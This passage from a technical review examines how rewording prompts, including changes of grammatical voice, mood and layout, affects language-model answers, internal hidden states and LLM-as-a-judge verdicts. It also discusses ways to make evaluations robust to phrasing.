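Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced sensitivity more than choosing a larger or instruction-tuned model did. For paraphrases on MMLU, the example lowered POSIX from 0.160 to 0.035 for Llama 2 7B, from 0.135 to 0.064 for the Llama 2 chat model, from 0.108 to 0.046 for Mistral, and from 0.126 to 0.085 for Mistral's instruction-tuned version. A second or third example made almost no further difference.

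The example may work partly by showing the model what format to answer in. Without one, a model can reply with a letter, the text of an option or the start of an explanation. A new wording may make it switch between these formats, which raises POSIX even if it chooses the same option.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only layout details such as capital letters, spaces and colons. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between layouts of the same task. The median spread across tasks, models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points, and neither larger size nor instruction tuning removed the sensitivity. Using five examples instead of one didn't help either, which is compatible with the POSIX results because the study didn't test prompts without examples.

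These models and their largest spreads are now historical, but the study is still a useful warning for experiments on grammar. If a rewording also moves a colon or adds a line break, the layout could affect accuracy more than the wording does.

### Newer models

In the results of Kostić and colleagues, the newer of two generations of small OpenAI models wasn't obviously more robust. On MMLU, syntactic changes lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 1.8 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 1.6, while synonyms lowered them by 9.3 and 8.3. GPT-5-Nano also lost more than GPT-4.1-Nano. On SQuAD, the differences between generations were small, and neither mini model consistently lost less.

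A strong model can be nearly insensitive to careful paraphrases. In *Brittlebench*, none of the three types lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by more than 0.4 points. Damaged text lowered it more, by 4.6 points when small words such as *the* and *of* were left out and by 4.3 points when there were typing errors. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its average loss from damaged text fell only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

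Models that grade other models' text appear much less stable. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested five models with several versions of each grading prompt and measured agreement between the grades with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same, but across rephrased prompts it averaged 0.47 for Kimi-K2.5, the newest of the five, 0.42 for GPT-4o and 0.34 for Llama 3.3. The rephrasings also changed things other than grammar, such as the role assigned to the model, so these results don't isolate the effect of syntax.

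The same paper argues that frontier models share the problem, based on a comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Their grades agreed well on objective tasks (0.82) and poorly on summaries (0.25). But agreement between two models doesn't show whether either one changes its own grades when the prompt changes, so the comparison can't tell us whether GPT-5.1 is more stable than GPT-4o.

Two other 2026 tests found smaller effects. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether AI could affect various work tasks. Under three rewordings of its instructions, 84% to 89% of its yes-or-no labels stayed the same, and most of the changes were between neighbouring levels of exposure. The rewordings also changed the order of the sections, so grammar was only one possible cause of the changes.

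*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether paraphrasing changes which one models attend to first, a living being or an object. Four models showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the living being first. Two other models had checked the paraphrases and accepted 262 of 285. The result is good evidence that the rewording didn't generally push decisions in one direction, but individual decisions could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

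*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), a test of creative writing, includes the most recent models in any of these comparisons. It asked ten models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to describe an alien creature. It then counted how many of ten features, such as the creature's senses and way of moving, differed in kind from those of animals on Earth. The original prompt was "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail."

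The effect of rewording depended on what changed. Merging two sentences into "Describe, in detail, a creature that lives on another planet" changed a model's score by an average of only 0.49 points out of ten. When the prompt instead used thephrase "an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth", all ten models scored higher, by 2.4 points on average. *Organism* includes plants and microbes, so a stranger creature is a reasonable response to the new word. Each reworded prompt had only ten responses per model, so small differences may be due to chance.

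No published test appears to isolate voice, mood, tense or modal verbs in the leading models of late 2026. The tests of closed models described here also score only the answers, not their probabilities. Access to probabilities was already limited in 2023, when OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Leidinger and colleagues noted this as an obstacle to testing GPT-3 with their method. All eight models in the main POSIX comparison were open-weight, so their full probabilities were available.

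## What happens inside the model when the phrasing changes?

Two wordings of one prompt produce different internal states in a language model, and the differences can affect the answer. One 2026 study relates the change in an answer's log-probability to the distance between the two prompts' internal states. Another study from that year copies internal states from one wording to another to find out which ones affect the answer. Its results suggest that the difference has largely reached the end of the prompt by the middle-to-late layers, but they don't show where it starts.

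The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector, and the running total after a layer is the token's hidden state. The model calculates the probabilities of the next token from the hidden state of the prompt's last token after the final layer.

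### A bound on the change in log-probability

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) treats the log-probability of an answer $y$ as a smooth function of a hidden state. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states at the same layer for two wordings, and let $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$.

If a hidden state were a single number, a small change in it would change the log-probability by about the slope of the function times the size of the change. A real hidden state has many numbers, each with its own slope, and the list of all these slopes is the gradient, written $\nabla$. Multiplying each slope by the change in its number and adding up the results gives the first-order expansion:

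$$\log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0) = \nabla \log P(y \mid h_0) \cdot \Delta h + \text{remainder}$$

The remainder shrinks with the square of the distance between the hidden states, so Liu and Chu drop it. The product that is left equals the length of the gradient, times the length of $\Delta h$, times the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine is never above 1 or below -1, which gives an upper bound (the double bars stand for length):

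$$\left| \log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0) \right| \lesssim \lVert \nabla \log P(y \mid h_0) \rVert \times \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

The actual change can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose the gradient has a length of 0.1 and the hidden states are 70 apart. The bound is then 7 nats, a factor of about 1,100 in probability. But two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a hidden state, typically have a cosine of about 1/64. At that angle, the change would be 0.11 nats, or about 12% in probability.

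A low bound doesn't guarantee a small change either, because it covers only the first-order part of the change. The remainder is small when the hidden states are close together, but it can be larger than the first-order part when they are far apart.

Liu and Chu calculated the bound for 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series, all small by current standards, with at most 4 billion parameters. The prompts combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. In Llama 3.2 3B, on a test of school science, the distance between hidden states rose from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient became shorter, but not by enough to compensate, so the bound rose through the layers, as it did in the other models.

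The templates differ in more than grammar. One begins "Could you provide a response to the following question" and another "Please answer the following question", so they differ in grammatical mood. They also differ in line breaks, and only some end with "Answer:".

### Do the hidden states really move apart?

Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread apart prompts with the same meaning, whereas an image classifier they trained grouped pictures of the same kind together. But they measured the two distances differently. They scaled the image classifier's vectors to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The language model's distance of 70 is only possible without that scaling.

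Hidden-state vectors get longer from layer to layer. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the length tends to grow whenever a layer's output points partly in the same direction as the running total to which it is added. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B. If two vectors quadruple in length and the angle between them stays the same, the distance between them also quadruples.

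The hidden states of unrelated texts also move apart with depth. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The distances between the passages' last hidden states grew with depth, as did the vectors' lengths, but the average cosine between the vectors hardly changed. So a growing distance between two paraphrases doesn't show that the model treats them as increasingly different.

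A hidden state's length affects the bound less than it affects the distance. Each layer rescales the hidden state before using it, so a change of a given size has less effect on a longer vector, and the gradient shrinks. The rise in the bound must also have another cause, possibly that attention gradually copies information about the wording from earlier tokens to the last position.

Testing whether models disperse paraphrases requires comparing them with other sentences, using a measure that ignores length. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) did this in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, using about 2,000 short sentences and a paraphrase of each, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". Their score is 1 if nearest neighbours in one set always have paraphrases that are nearest neighbours in the other, and 0 if the two sets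 are unrelated. In DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), the score was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and clearly lower again only in the very last, so by this measure the model brings paraphrases together for most of its depth. Smaller Qwen and Gemma models gave broadly similar results.

Sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings had similar vectors in every layer, so later layers still have access to the grammar. Acevedo and colleagues also averaged the vectors of sentences with the same grammatical pattern and removed that component from each sentence's vector. A classifier's best accuracy at naming the pattern fell from 85% to 10%, but the correct paraphrase was still among the three closest matches 90% of the time, compared with 85% before. When they instead removed the average of a sentence's translations, the classifier's accuracy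 stayed at 85%, but the paraphrase was among the three closest matches only 66% of the time. The model thus stores grammar and meaning partly separately.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, which covers 50 open models, reports that small changes to a prompt can greatly alter how its words interact inside the model even when the output stays the same.

### Which edits increase the bound?

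For a fixed original prompt, the bound depends only on the distance to the new hidden state. Liu and Chu used this distance to compare seven kinds of edit. Moving the closing instruction to the start of the prompt increased the distance more than adding a word such as *below* near the end. Of three other kinds, typing errors usually increased it most, followed by formatting errors, such as extra spaces, and then by replacing one to three words with synonyms.

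Liu and Chu's results conflict on whether replacing a word or shifting word positions has the larger effect. In the main text, the distance is larger for shifted words, but in the appendix it is larger for replaced words in every case. None of the seven edits isolates voice, mood, tense or modal verbs.

They also compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure. It is the share of all pairs of templates for the same question in which the model is right with one template and wrong with the other. Within each series, models with a higher average bound also had a higher score. But each series has only two or three models, so any other property that changes with model size could produce the same pattern.

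In nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in the answer's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) than the question did. This may have little effect on which option the model picks, because a prompt that ends with "Answer:" makes every option letter more likely as the next token and so can raise the scores of A, B, C and D together. Consistent with this, the log-probabilities of wrong options changed by about as much as those of correct ones.

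### Copying a hidden state from one prompt to another

Activation patching tests the effect of a hidden state directly. The experimenter replaces some of a model's internal values with values stored from a run on a different input, and observes how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with *Paris*, and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with *Rome*. The experimenter stores a hidden state from the first prompt and inserts it at the same layer and position while the model processes the second. If the answer shifts towards *Paris*, the inserted state was enough to carry the difference between the prompts.

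Liu and Chu used this method, which they call activation steering, to set the distance between two wordings to zero at one layer. The table shows the average change in the correct answer's log-probability between wordings for Qwen1.5-4B on the school science test.

| Layer at which the hidden state was copied | Change (nats) | As a factor in probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.49 | 12 |
| a quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
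| halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

In every other combination of model and test, the change also shrank at all three depths, and it shrank most at the deepest. This is stronger evidence than the bound because Liu and Chu altered the hidden states and measured the result instead of inferring it from an approximation.

Part of the result is true by construction, though. Copying the hidden state at the last position after the last layer always makes the two outputs identical, so copying closer to the output should generally leave less of a difference. Copying the hidden states at every position would also remove the whole difference, at any layer, which is why *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) avoids copying all positions.

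Liu and Chu don't state which positions they overwrote, but they must have left some unchanged, because some difference remained. Later layers could still use attention to retrieve information about the original wording from those positions. The derivation doesn't account for this because it represents each prompt by a single vector. If two prompts end with the same token, their vectors at the last position can be identical before the first layer. The bound for that position is then zero, even though the answers can differ.

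The experiment also can't show that the distance between hidden states is what affects the answer. Copying a hidden state changes its direction as well as its distance from the other one, and a small difference in one direction could affect the answer more than a large difference in another.

### Political statements in different constructions

Huang and colleagues studied grammar more directly. They asked instruction-tuned Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models to act as voters and rate the 239 policy statements on the seven-point scale. They also rewrote the statements as passives, clefts and support-verb constructions and had the models rate those versions. Versions with the opposite meaning came from the same existing dataset as the originals.

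A cleft divides a statement into two clauses to emphasize one part. "The state should fund railways" becomes "It is railways that the state should fund" (an *it*-cleft) or "What the state should fund is railways" (a *wh*-cleft). The support-verb version is "The state should provide funding for railways".

The next table gives the flip rates. The first column covers single rewrites of all six kinds, and negations and opposites produce the high ends of its ranges. The second column covers statements that combine two of the meaning-preserving rewrites, such as a cleft in the passive.

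| Model | Flip rate, single rewrites | Flip rate, two meaning-preserving rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.5% to 27.0% | 12.6% to 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% to 19.0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% to 23.0% | 6.8% to 16.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% to 14.3% | 0% to 3.1% |

The larger models' rates are low partly because these models often don't take sides, and only pairs with two clear answers count. Gemma 3 4B gave clear answers to nearly all statements, but the 12B model gave them to only slightly more than half. Shifts in the average rating are more informative because they include every pair. The following figures, calculated from Huang and colleagues' variance decomposition, are typical gaps between the original and the rewrite, in points on the seven-point scale.

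| Model | Passive | *It*-cleft | *Wh*-cleft | Support verb | Two different policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Most of the shifts are between half a point and just over one point. The last column gives the typical gap between the ratings of two different policies in the passive comparison. In Gemma 3 4B, switching to the passive moved the rating about half as far as switching to another policy. The larger models' ratings shifted less, but they also differed less between policies. As a share of the gap between policies, the passive's effect fell from 52% to 37% in Gemma and from 49% to 39% in Qwen, a smaller improvement than in the raw shifts.

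Random sampling explains almost none of this, since each rating is an average of 30 answers. Changes in meaning may explain more. An *it*-cleft tends to exclude alternatives, so a supporter of railways could reasonably agree less with "It is railways that the state should fund". Some passives are also poor English. One of Huang and colleagues' examples begins "Vaccination certificate should be able to be requested by organizers of events". A lower rating might result from the awkward wording rather than the passive itself.

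### Tracing the shift through the layers

Huang and colleagues then used activation patching to find where the shifts could be undone. They ran the model on the original statement and stored the output of each layer, along with the separate outputs of its attention and MLP. Next, they ran it on the rewritten statement, replacing one of these values at a time with the stored one. Finally, they compared the probabilities of the seven ratings, using the Wasserstein distance $W_1$:

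$$R = 1 - \frac{W_1(\text{original}, \text{patched})}{W_1(\text{original}, \text{rewrite})}$$

If the rewrite moved the ratings by 1.2 points and the patched run is 0.3 points from the original, the restoration score $R$ is 0.75. A score of 1 means patching completely restored the original ratings, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative score means it moved the ratings further from the originals.

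Copying whole-layer outputs in the middle-to-late layers restored the ratings most. Copying only the attention or MLP output worked much less well, which is expected because each is a single addition, while a whole-layer output also contains everything the earlier layers have added. In the larger models, copying these single additions mostly moved the ratings towards neutral instead of restoring them, possibly because the copied value disrupted the computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a copied value may not fit its new context, and recommends copying unrelated states as a control.

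Huang and colleagues patched only the last position of the prompt, just after "Score:". A rewrite usually has a different number of tokens from the original, so the earlier positions don't line up. The model produces its rating at the last position, so patching a late enough layer there would restore the original rating whatever had caused the shift. The earliest layer where patching starts to restore the rating is more informative, because it indicates when the relevant information has reached the last position. It doesn't show which words the information came from or which layers first processed them differently.

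*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested patching at different positions in pairs of active and passive sentences, such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the model should continue with *linguist*. Patching was effective at the subject of the first sentence in the early layers and at the last token in the late layers, so patching only the last token would have missed the effect in the early layers. Such an experiment is also possible with prompts of different lengths. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* matches positions in such prompts by using section markers that both contain.

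*Hallucination-R1* (2026) found a similar pattern without patching. It converted the hidden state at each layer into probabilities for the competing answers, as if that layer were the last. In a few examples where a paraphrase turned a right answer wrong, the probabilities for the two wordings differed little in the early and middle layers and more in the late ones. The earlier layers could still have differed in a way that this conversion doesn't detect.

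Huang and colleagues' patching results are less informative about grammar than their ratings. They patched only rewrites that had produced enough flips, which in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B were negations and opposites. For those, they chose pairs in which the model had correctly changed sides. The results for the two larger models therefore show how a justified change of answer reaches the output. Gemma 3 4B is the only model in which they patched passives.

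They suggest that once different rewrites cause a shift, they affect the rating through largely the same mechanism, because restoration was strongest in similar layers for all of them. But all the rewrites end at the same position and ask for the same kind of rating, so different mechanisms earlier on could still produce similar results there.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give a reason to expect a model to use different components when the phrasing changes. They looked for circuits, small sets of connected components that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task, in versions of the same task that differed in syntax (including active and passive), complexity or subject matter. Each version's circuit also worked for the other version in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked for both versions,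 and in seven, neither did. These totals combine all three kinds of difference, so they don't show how often a change from active to passive alone makes a model use different components.

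## How much of the measured sensitivity comes from the test, and how can a test guard against it?

Some of the sensitivity in published results comes from the scoring. Many tests accept only one form of the right answer, so a rewording can lower a model's score by changing the form of its answer, even when the meaning stays the same. Having a second language model judge the answers by their meaning removes much of this effect, but rewording the judging model's instructions also changes its verdicts.

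### Equivalent answers compete for probability

Many multiple-choice tests count the most probable of the listed options as the model's choice. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, illustrate a weakness of this method with the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are *coffee cup*, *whirlpool bath*, *cup* and *puddle*. Only *whirlpool bath* makes sense, but a model is more likely to write *bathtub*, which isn't an option. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so any probability the model gives to *bathtub* is unavailable to *whirlpool bath*. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition.

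In the following invented example, rewording the question changes only which name for a bath the model prefers.

| Answer | Probability, first wording | Probability, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| whirlpool bath (listed) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| bathtub (not listed) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| puddle (listed) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With both wordings, the two names for a bath have a combined probability of 0.55, compared with 0.20 for a puddle. The test still marks the answer to the first wording right and the answer to the second wrong, because it compares only the listed options.

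Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral text, such as "? the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{neutral text})}$$

A rare phrase such as *whirlpool bath* has a low probability in both places, so its rarity mostly cancels, much as word frequency does in SLOR. This score was best or tied for best on 63% to 87% of the datasets, depending on the size of the GPT-2 or GPT-3 model.

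The correction didn't make the models less sensitive to the prompt, though. Across 15 prompts for judging film reviews, it raised the average accuracy of all eight models, but also raised the standard deviation between prompts for seven of them. For the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, the standard deviation rose from 9.0 to 15.7 percentage points. The answers in that test were single words from a fixed list, so competition between synonyms may have mattered less than in the bath question.

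Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can affect the result at all. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the two most probable options, and $m$ the total probability of all the listed options. Competition can't change the model's choice if

$$1 - m < p_1 - p_2$$

because even if all the remaining probability belonged to synonyms of the second option, that option would still be behind. If *whirlpool bath* has 0.55 and *puddle* 0.35, at most 0.10 is left over, which is less than the gap of 0.20.

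Listing the options in the prompt and adding two worked examples nearly eliminated competition between forms of the same answer for instruction-tuned models. Such competition could then have affected at most 5% of the items on any of three datasets, and Holtzman and colleagues' correction for it generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models. Leidinger and colleagues used no worked examples and mostly base models, so competition between forms such as *yes* and *Yes* may explain part of their results.

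### Judging free answers by their meaning

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six tests with 12 prompt templates each. They first scored the answers in the usual ways, such as comparing the probabilities of the options or matching words. Then they let the models answer freely and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning.

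The difference was largest for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. With probability scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25%, which is what guessing would achieve, to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the new range as 17 points, but 12 values with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't span more than about 2.5, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.) One template includes an instruction to begin the reply with "I have chosen option", so the option's letter isn't the natural next token, and scoring the letter's probability at that point may miss the answer the model would have given.

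The next table shows how similar the models' rankings were across templates, measured as an average rank correlation. Each row compares the two scoring methods on the same models. The last column comes from a separate check in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per test.

| Test | Usual scoring | Model as judge | Questions with the same verdict for all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
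| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

On MATH, the usual scoring already recognized equivalent formulas, so using a language model as the judge brought no improvement. Better scoring can therefore solve the problem without a language model.

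The last column weakens the claim that models are robust. Across all six tests, only 73% of questions were answered consistently right or consistently wrong under all 12 templates. The other 27% were answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. Average accuracy hardly moved because these changes largely cancelled out. That is acceptable for comparing models, but not for a user who asks a question in only one wording, since the wording may determine whether the answer is right.

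These templates also differed in much more than grammar, including whether the options were lettered or numbered, the requested reply format and, on MATH, the worked examples. So the study doesn't estimate the effect of voice or mood alone. It does show that the stability isn't limited to recent models. With the judge, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points.

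A question's grammar can change the score of a correct answer when the scoring is rigid. Where the correct answer is "the teacher", a model might answer "Who bought the laptop?" with "the teacher" and "By whom was the laptop bought?" with "by the teacher". A common word-overlap score ignores *the* but counts *by* as an extra word, so the second answer gets an F1 of 0.67 instead of 1. A small drop on a test scored this way, such as SQuAD, may include differences that no reader would call errors.

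Letting models answer freely doesn't remove all sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, which asks models to write short programs. When they split words in the prompt with stray spaces, models copied the splits into their code, and almost all the programs failed. The scoring wasn't at fault, because the code didn't run, even though the intended logic was often still correct. However, these were typing errors, and changing a sentence from active to passive doesn't introduce anything as harmful for a model to copy.

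Leidinger and colleagues compared statements, questions and commands, but nobody appears to have repeated the comparison using free-form answers scored by a judge. It is unclear how much of the 23-point gap for OPT 1.3b would remain under such a test.

### Asking about a sentence or reading its probability

Judging free answers is a good remedy when the answer is what matters, but Hu and Levy (2023) argue in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that it is a poor way to find out what a model has learned about grammar. They compared two methods on six Flan-T5 and GPT-3 models. One method checks whether the model gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". The other asks the model which sentence is better English, or whether one of them is a good sentence.

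Reading the models' probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking them. The two methods agreed less as the question became less like next-word prediction. The comparison was somewhat unfair when the models judged one sentence at a time, because the probability method always compared two. But reading probabilities generally still worked better when the question showed both sentences.

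A model can give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one and still answer wrongly when asked about it. Hu and Levy conclude that such a wrong answer isn't good evidence that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge. The models they tested are old and don't include ChatGPT or GPT-4. Asking also makes the result depend on how the question is phrased. If a researcher asks how natural a passive sentence sounds, the wording of the question can influence the answer as well as the passive.

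### The judge is sensitive too

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found low agreement between reworded grading prompts across 825 conditions, which cover 33 combinations of dataset and type of judgement, each tested with five models and five wordings. In one wording, for example, the model is asked "Is the response understandable?", and in another, whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend".

The paper reports several levels of agreement, all as Fleiss' kappa.

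| What differed between the judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|
| nothing (five identical runs) | 0.89 |
| the person and the wording | 0.80 |
| the wording, within one model | 0.40 |
| apparently both the model and the wording | 0.24 |

The paper's text reports a fall from 0.89 to 0.24 but never defines the lower figure, which it splits into 0.21 for yes-or-no judgements and 0.28 for the rest. The averages for single models in the main table are higher, at about 0.34 and 0.46. The 0.24 therefore probably pools the verdicts of different models, which can disagree even with identical instructions. The single-model figure of 0.40 is the better estimate of the effect of rewording, and the drop from 0.89 is still large.

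The human figure comes from ten annotators, who rated 650 items with the same reworded instructions. At least three people rated each item, so the figure also reflects disagreement between people, which tilts the comparison in the models' favor. But the paper doesn't explain how it "normalized" the human figures to a scale from 0 to 1. If it linearly rescaled them from a range of -1 to 1, the ordinary kappa would be 0.60, and people would still be more consistent than the models, but by a smaller margin.

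Some of the models' disagreement may be reasonable. For example, one wording of the instructions for rating answers from 1 to 5 defines only the ends of the scale, while another says that a 3 means the answer conveys about half of the reference information. A judge that uses this extra definition will sometimes rightly give a different score.

The instability matters less for averages than for single verdicts. On three datasets with human scores, the default wording's correlation with those scores was within 0.02 of the best wording's. Rankings of four models stayed identical across wordings on one dialogue test but changed substantially on a test of factual correctness, where Kendall's tau averaged 0.18. With four models and 100 items, close scores could explain many of these changes in rank.

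Instruction syntax explained agreement between models no better than chance, but this finding is stronger evidence about commands ("Compare") and statements ("Your task is to compare") than about modal verbs. The paper's example of modal phrasing, "You should compare", doesn't occur in the tested prompts.

Hua and colleagues' judge had an easier task, since it only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference. Its verdicts agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.92), and a judge from another company gave nearly the same accuracies. But Hua and colleagues didn't reword the judge's instructions, so their study can't show how much rewording them would have changed its verdicts.

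### Do people react to rewording as well?

If people also change their answers when an instruction changes, perfect stability may be too strict a standard for a model. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open-weight models the same altered instructions for rating how offensive a text is and for naming the emotion in it. They compared the distribution of answers under the altered and original instructions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases as they differ more.

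| | Average divergence | Standard deviation between cases |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Models | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The averages misleadingly make people look more sensitive than the models, because Li and colleagues had only ten human answers for each text and wording, compared with 100 from each model. Two groups of ten people would differ noticeably even if both read the same instruction. The standard deviations are more informative, because they show that human divergence was about the same whatever the change, as one would expect if it were mostly sampling noise, while the models' divergence was very small for some changes and large for others.

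However, people's answers also showed a statistically significant change in eight of the 18 comparisons. Most of these involved changes to the answer labels, added definitions or a request for a confidence score. Inserting *or* before the last label in the list, the change closest to grammar in the human study, had no significant effect on either task.

Only the models received the instruction as a command ("Rate" instead of "How do you rate"), so there is no human figure for comparison. Across four tasks and five models, the divergence was at most 0.10 in 17 of 20 cases, and the largest was 0.19. Reversing or shuffling the order of the labels usually had a much larger effect. The change from question to command was therefore minor for these instruction-tuned models.

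### Using several phrasings

The most direct protection is to run a test in several phrasings and report the mean and spread of the scores. In 2024, Chatterjee and colleagues noted that announcements of widely used models often contained no analysis of prompt sensitivity.

An invented example shows how much several phrasings can help. Suppose a model answers 77% of 500 items correctly. The standard error from the choice of items is the square root of 0.77 × 0.23 / 500, or 1.9 percentage points. Suppose also that accuracy varies between phrasings with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the tester picks $k$ phrasings at random from all the reasonable ones, the total error is

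$$\sqrt{1.9^2 + \frac{4^2}{k}}$$

This gives 4.4 points for one phrasing and 2.3 for ten. The next table compares ways of spending the effort.

| Items | Phrasings | Answers needed | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 4.4 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 10, one per item at random | 500 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 10, all for every item | 5,000 | 2.3 or slightly less |

Testing ten times as many items barely reduces the error, because every item has the same phrasing and so shares the error it causes. Randomly assigning one of ten phrasings to each item nearly halves the error without adding any prompts. Testing every item in all ten phrasings takes ten times as many prompts and makes the average only slightly more accurate, but it also shows which answers change with the phrasing.

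The gain from using more phrasings depends on how much the phrasing affects the score. A change between active and passive would more typically produce a standard deviation of 1 point. The error would then be 2.1 points with one phrasing and 1.9 with ten, so adding items would help more than adding phrasings. When comparing two models, testers should use the same phrasings for both, so that any effect the models share cancels. Some of the effect will remain, because a phrasing that suits one model often doesn't suit another.

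To estimate the effect of passives in general, researchers can use matched pairs of wordings and a mixed-effects model, which treats both the items and the pairs as samples. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability of a correct answer to item $i$ with a wording from pair $k$, and let *passive* be 1 for the passive version and 0 for the active one:

$$\log \frac{p_{ik}}{1 - p_{ik}} = \alpha + u_i + v_k + (\beta + w_k) \times \text{passive}$$

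Here $\alpha$ sets the overall level, $u_i$ is how easy item $i$ is, and $v_k$ is how well pair $k$ works in general. $\beta$ is the average effect of the passive, and $w_k$ is how far pair $k$ departs from that average. The analysis treats $u$, $v$ and $w$ as random draws from larger populations, so the uncertainty in $\beta$ reflects the choice of wordings as well as the choice of items. This analysis doesn't help if the rewriting has changed the content, as some of the synonym replacements on MMLU did.

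Using several phrasings also improves a judge's agreement with human scores. In *Prompt Lottery*, the default instructions gave correlations with human scores of 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 on the three datasets. Averaging the scores from five wordings raised these to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54. Keeping only the scores that more than half of the wordings agreed on gave correlations of up to 0.63, but that method drops the items without a majority, which are probably the hard ones. When the researchers used the average for those items instead, the result beat plain averaging on only one of the three datasets. They didn't test whether judging repeatedly with a single wording would help as much.

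Using five wordings takes five times as many calls as using one. To reduce this, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict whether the first verdict would match the majority, and requested more verdicts only when it predicted a mismatch. They report that this selective aggregation recovers 86% of the full method's decisions with about two calls per item instead of five.

The estimate of two calls is probably too low for ratings with more than two levels. It is based on the classifier accepting 69% of all items after one call, but that figure applies only to items whose first verdict matches the majority, which make up 44% of items in the paper. The classifier also wrongly accepts 15% of the others, so about 39% of all items would stop after one call. With the paper's average of 4.2 calls for the rest, the overall average is about three calls per item. For yes-or-no judgements,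 the first verdict matched the majority 95% of the time, so a second wording is seldom worth the extra call.
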